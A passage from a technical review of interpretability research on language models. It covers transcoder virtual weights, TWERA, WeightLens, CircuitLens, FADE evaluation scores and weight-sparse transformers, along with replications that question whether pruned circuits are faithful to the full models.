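4. They repeated the analysis on another prompt and found the same contributors.

The researchers guessed that the unit responds to the word "all", whatever the context. When they then looked at the prompts, they found that it responds most strongly to "All" and less to "all". They got the words from the weights but used the activations to choose which connections to follow, so the explanation didn't come from weights alone.

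The researchers counted five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly guessed that a unit was largely uninterpretable and sometimes fired on Cyrillic text. In one failure, they concluded that a unit responds to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics. Connections can therefore lead to too narrow a label, just as a small set of examples can.

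### Interference between learned features

The 24,576 units of each transcoder share a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their vectors still overlap and interfere. Ameisen and colleagues examined this problem in cross-layer transcoders, which they trained for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer unit has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight to a later unit is the dot product of the later unit's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that the cross-layer unit writes before that point.

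One unit in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Some of its largest virtual weights connect it to a similar unit and to one for Ultimate frisbee, but many others connect it to units that seem unrelated or are hard to interpret. The researchers attribute this to interference between units that are never active together.

To filter out such connections, they multiply each virtual weight by a number that depends on how the two units behave on real text:

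TWERA = virtual weight × average of (a_source × a_target) / average of a_target

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and a_source and a_target are the activations of the source and target. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. The researchers chose this weighting because weak activations are often polysemantic.

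Here is an example with made-up numbers. The target promotes names of games, has a bias of −5, and has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 6 on four tokens. It receives input from four sources:

| Source | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game already named | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Insurance | 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Frisbee | 4, 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Sport | 0, 0, 50, 50 | 0.1 | 5 |

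TWERA removes the connection from the insurance unit, which is never active at the same time as the target. It also removes the inhibitory connection, even though only that connection keeps the target from firing on the first token. Under TWERA, a source that always silences its target looks the same as an unrelated one. This can hide important connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, units for familiar people and things suppress units that make the model say it can't answer.

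Another problem is that the sport unit ranks almost as high as the frisbee unit despite its tiny virtual weight, because its activations are so large. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections like this, so TWERA does more than remove interference. Still, far more of the game unit's top connections made sense when ranked by TWERA.

However, TWERA also depends on the text used to compute it, and a different dataset could produce a different graph.

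The researchers' other remedy was to study fewer units. They ran 10,000 addition problems through the model and kept only the units that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were easy to interpret. For example, a unit that detects when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 excites units for sums that end in 5. This method also needs data to choose the units, but it doesn't change the virtual weights.

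### Labels from weights, with a check

Golimblevskaia and colleagues wanted to avoid TWERA's dependence on a dataset. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than comparable connections, and then checks the resulting label by running the model on single tokens. It works through the layers from first to last:

1. Multiply the unit's encoder vector by the embedding of every token. Tokens with outlying scores (a z-score above 4 or 4.5, depending on the model) become candidates for the label.
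2. Compute the unit's virtual weights from all units in earlier layers. If a weight has a z-score above 3, add the tokens from that earlier unit's label to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and keep the tokens that activate the unit.
4. Merge different forms of the same word, such as "prepare" and "preparing".

The label can also include tokens that the decoder vector promotes, but these made the labels less clear in all ten layers the researchers tested.

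A unit in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the second step is useful. It responds to "all", but the embeddings that best match its encoder vector belong to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A unit in layer 18 connects to it very strongly and has "All", "all" and "ALL" as its best matches, so the layer 20 unit inherits the right candidates. On the phrase "The team completed all", that connection made the second-largest contribution to the layer 20 unit, after the embedding of "all".

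The third step removes many false candidates, but it can also remove correct ones. One layer-3 unit fires on Python code that draws graphs. A unit for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates the layer-3 unit without the surrounding code. In the published example, the only token that passes the third step is "receptor", which does activate the unit, so the resulting label is true but omits the unit's response to graph-drawing code.

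WeightLens found at least one valid token for 58.8% of the units in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share was high in the early layers. It fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many units respond only to very specific contexts, but not in those of GPT-2. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how Gemma and Llama encode the positions of tokens, but the three sets of transcoders also came from different research groups.

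The units without a label seem to be hard to describe by any method, since descriptions based on examples also scored worse for them.

### The FADE scores

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated the labels with FADE, a framework that several of them had helped to develop. It gives each description four scores:

- **Clarity:** A language model writes text that fits the description. The score is 1 if this text activates the unit much more strongly than ordinary text does, and 0 if there is no difference.
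- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates how closely ordinary passages match the description. The score is high if the matching passages activate the unit more strongly than other passages.
- **Purity:** This uses the same passages but measures whether the unit's strongest activations are all on passages that match.
- **Faithfulness:** Researchers raise, lower or remove the unit's activation, and a language model judges whether the described concept appears more or less often in the output.

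Responsiveness and purity can differ a great deal. Suppose a unit is tested on 1,000 passages. Five passages with plotting code activate it most strongly, and five that mention receptors come next. If the description is "receptor", the matching passages rank above 990 of the 995 others, so responsiveness is high. Purity is the average precision, which is calculated by taking the share of passages that match from the top of the ranking down to each match, then averaging those shares. Here the shares are 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, so purity is about 0.35.

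In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared WeightLens with descriptions that a language model wrote from 15 strongly activating passages per unit. Each cell gives the score for WeightLens first:

| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.67 |
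| 18 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.65 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity in all ten layers tested. Its responsiveness was higher only from layer 12 onwards. Faithfulness was no more than 0.15 for any method in any layer, perhaps because changing a single unit has little effect when other units perform similar functions.

WeightLens has an advantage in clarity partly because it keeps only tokens that activate the unit by themselves, so text written around those tokens will probably activate it too. The low purity shows that such labels miss some of what the units respond to, because no single token reveals it.

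### Clusters of inputs for one unit

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens for units that depend on context. It takes 100 passages from a dataset, chosen to activate a unit at levels from weak to strong, and finds the earlier units and attention heads that contributed most in each. It then hides every word that neither activated the unit nor contributed through attention, and gives a language model only the remaining words.

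Before this, CircuitLens clusters the passages by their contributors, much as PURE and DUNE do, but includes attention heads and units from all earlier layers. The similarity of two passages is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one passage has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The language model describes each cluster separately and then combines the descriptions.

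One layer-21 unit often fires on uninformative words such as "in" and "our". CircuitLens found that in one cluster, these words come from anatomical text, and the unit promotes words for body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". In another cluster, the contributing units include ones for dashes and for phrases like "by-the-book". A list of the words that activate this unit would not have shown either pattern.

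The average number of clusters per unit was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. This suggests that learned features can be polysemantic too, but the evidence is weak. The researchers' settings often split a unit with one meaning into several clusters. For example, a unit for colours had one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black boxes and bags, while a looser setting put all its passages together. Units in layer 0 also have no earlier units that could contribute to them, so they would have few clusters even if they were polysemantic.

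CircuitLens works better with more data. With passages from 2.3 billion tokens, its descriptions had higher clarity in all ten layers than descriptions based on examples. With only 24 million tokens, they had lower responsiveness in every layer. Adding WeightLens tokens to the descriptions from the small dataset raised their clarity in nine of the ten layers and left it unchanged in the other, so the weights can partly make up for missing data. Even on the small dataset, analysing 1,000 units takes about eight hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, analysing all the transcoder units in Gemma-2-2B would take more than 3,000 hours.

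### What the approximation loses

A graph of transcoder units describes the transcoders, which imitate the network imperfectly. Dunefsky and colleagues found a unit whose activation on "caught" was 19.97 in "He was caught" and 0.81 in "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so the graph represents this distinction much less clearly than the original network does.

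Errors also add up over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million units. The most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of the prompts they tested. They left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the figure might be higher on ordinary text.

For graphs of a single prompt, the researchers correct each layer's error with an error node, which has no incoming edges. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. In one example, a user asks for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal.

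Even a transcoder without errors could work differently from the layer it imitates. Suppose a neuron responds to feature P, and P and Q always occur together in the training text. A transcoder unit that responds to Q would reproduce the neuron's output perfectly on this text. The unit's strongest incoming edges might come from units for Q, even if Q contributes nothing through the neuron's own input weights.

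Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed units for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer version moved all the Copenhagen units to the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the graph is wrong about how the original model works if that model does pass the information back and forth.

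The researchers tested their graphs by changing units and measuring the effects in the original model. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first unit. They also compared the effects of the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about connections between nearby layers than about long chains.

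A transcoder unit also doesn't correspond to any particular neuron. ROTATE split neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma into channels, for example, but that neuron won't appear in a graph of transcoder units. The graph may show what the whole layer does, and the neuron may contribute to several units, but its own weights don't appear in any of the edges.

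## Can a network be trained so that its neurons have few connections?

Researchers can train a network so that each neuron has few connections, then read those connections directly instead of replacing the neurons with transcoder units. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models for Python code, in a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Forcing weights to zero

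The models are transformers much like GPT-2. After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest weights in every matrix, by absolute size, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two nonzero weights, then 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The model starts out dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

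The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The main exception is a dense table of scores for each possible next token given only the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of consecutive tokens.

Sparse weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream, called residual channels, less arbitrary than in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would turn most of the zeros into nonzero weights. If a neuron reads from only four channels, a person can examine all its inputs, provided they know what each channel represents.

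### Pruning the model to one task

The models still have between about 1 and 15 million nonzero weights, so the researchers look for the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, Gao and colleagues prune the model as follows:

1. Treat as a node every neuron, every coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys and values, and every place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel.
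2. Give each node a number, and keep the node only if the number is positive.
3. Fix every other node at its average activation on the training text.
4. Adjust the numbers to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node kept.
5. Find the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target error, usually 0.15 nats. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

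The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the edges of the circuit. The original weights don't change, but the researchers rescale and shift the final token scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. They ran 256 pruning attempts for each pair of model and task to find good settings.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. One model does this with 12 nodes and nine edges:

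| From | To | Role of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Activates the neuron on double quotes |
| Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Activates the neuron on single quotes |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 985 | Marks the token as a quote |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Marks the token as a quote |
| Neuron 863 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for double quotes |
| Neuron 2790 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for single quotes |
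| Channel 985 | Key of attention head 82 | Draws attention to the opening quote |
| Channel 460 | Value of attention head 82 | Supplies the type of quote |
| Value of attention head 82 | Channel 83 | Passes the type to the current token |

Both neurons are in the first MLP layer, and the attention head is in layer 10. The head's query is roughly constant, so it has no incoming edge.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the opening quote has a value of 1 in channel 985, and a value of 1 in channel 460 if it is double or −1 if it is single. Nineteen other tokens have 0 in both channels. If the query is 5, its product with the key is 5 for the quote and 0 for every other token, so the quote's attention score is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or about 0.89. The head writes 0.89 to channel 83 if the quote was double and −0.89 if it was single, and the sign determines which closing token gets the higher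 score.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges, so 32 of them play no part in the explanation. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the query really is constant. They fixed it at one value, and this simplification raised the error on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats, about 18% of the 0.000147-nat increase from removing the query.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

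Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A later head responds only if the average is high enough, and its response makes the model output two closing brackets.

This explanation predicts that long lists will confuse the model. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model does make this mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment can also make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

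A successful prediction about the full model is better evidence than a small circuit. However, the researchers found the circuit by pruning, and doubt that anyone could easily trace it from the weights alone. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

### Smaller circuits and weaker models

Averaged over the tasks, a sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same error on ordinary code. Reducing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model better at predicting code. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training on more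 text tended to make the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. The researchers don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

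Counting edges may also exaggerate how much simpler the circuits are, because the same set of nodes has fewer edges when most weights are zero. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image transformers. The circuits for recognising a class then had about three or nine times fewer weights, but their share of the model's nodes rose from 15.0% by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. These networks were originally trained with dense weights, so training with sparse weights could still produce circuits with fewer nodes.

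### Does the full model use these circuits?

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that does well on a task, so it could find a set that works differently from the full model. In February 2026, a researcher who repeated the experiments with models trained on simple English stories reported evidence of this problem.

The replication used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing a full stop or a question mark to end a sentence. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's on both pronoun tasks, so their advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

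The researcher then found four reasons to doubt the circuits:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary version of the task.
- One circuit left out an important step. In the full model, an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to all tokens, which works only because the remaining value nodes are almost inactive on everything except names.
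- Some nodes changed their meaning. One node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
- Many circuits failed on sentences that the full model handled well. When the two names have different genders, a circuit can match the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Only matching the first name works when both have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, but many of the 77 circuits that reached the target error gave it a probability close to zero.

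Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. A few nodes can then have as much effect as many nodes in the full model. Holding the divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. On sentences with two names of the same gender, this change improved a larger model's circuits but worsened a smaller model's.

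Zhang also limits this amplification and trains each circuit to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. Training therefore no longer rewards a circuit for solving the task better than the model does.

The replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero. This usually gave smaller circuits than using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but averages may give more faithful results. Gao and colleagues argue that removing nodes should harm performance much more often than it helps, so their method probably doesn't make circuits look better than they are. The nonsense task shows that this argument can fail, at least when removed nodes are set to zero.

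They also removed the circuits from the full models, and performance on the tasks fell sharply. The full models therefore need those nodes, but the nodes may not do the same thing there as in the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't pass stricter tests, such as replacing supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs.

### Reading single weights without pruning

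The neurons of a sparse model could still be readable, because the faithfulness problem concerns pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on the full models. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python functions to identify those places from the nearby tokens, and the researchers kept the best one.

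Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.0004 nats. Restoring it only where the function applies reverses 90% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else reverses 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is also 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its average score on new text was reliably high, with a threshold of 0.75:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
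| Sparse model for Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model for simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model for simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training seems to make individual weights much easier to describe, but most nonzero weights still failed. Some may have failed because the functions can't express abstract ideas, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

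This test also supports two edges of the quotation-mark circuit without relying on pruning. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99, and the weight from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. But the weight from channel 294 to neuron 863 scored 0.

The weights can also show things about a neuron that its strongest examples don't. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its negative weights matter most on "thought" and "believed", which suggests that they keep the neuron from responding to these similar verbs. But even this neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, 66 of which had effects too small to analyse.

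Readable neurons may not require sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, only eight of which could be active at each token. A language model then used descriptions of 100 neurons to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that had the same error on ordinary text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. But each neuron can still have a nonzero weight from every coordinate of the residual stream, so its connections aren't necessarily easier to read.

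### What do sparse models show about dense ones?

The readable neurons described so far belong to specially trained models, and an ordinary dense model could perform the same task differently. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which are maps that translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense model at each layer. The training rewards accurate translation. It also runs part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and rewards outputs that match the dense model's.

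The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quote made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel that helps determine whether a line should end in a colon had a smaller effect.

These results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the type of quote and uses it. They don't show that its neurons compute that direction the same way the sparse model's neurons do. The tests cover only two tasks in a four-layer model, with channels chosen by hand. Dense models of similar ability also make the long-list mistake, which is another hint of a shared mechanism.

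Other work suggests that making a model sparse changes how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2's attention connections sparse. The resulting circuits overlapped with the original model's by only about 40–50%. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. If dense language models are similar, explaining a neuron in a sparse model won't explain any particular neuron in a dense one.

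Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates intermediate units with few incoming and outgoing connections. At similar accuracy, the method gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoders did and needed less than 1% as much training data. They applied it to single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and to all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small after some further training.

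However, the intermediate units aren't the model's neurons, and a unit with few connections may not have a clear meaning. If it connects to the residual stream of a dense model, the few coordinates it reads or writes are still arbitrary.
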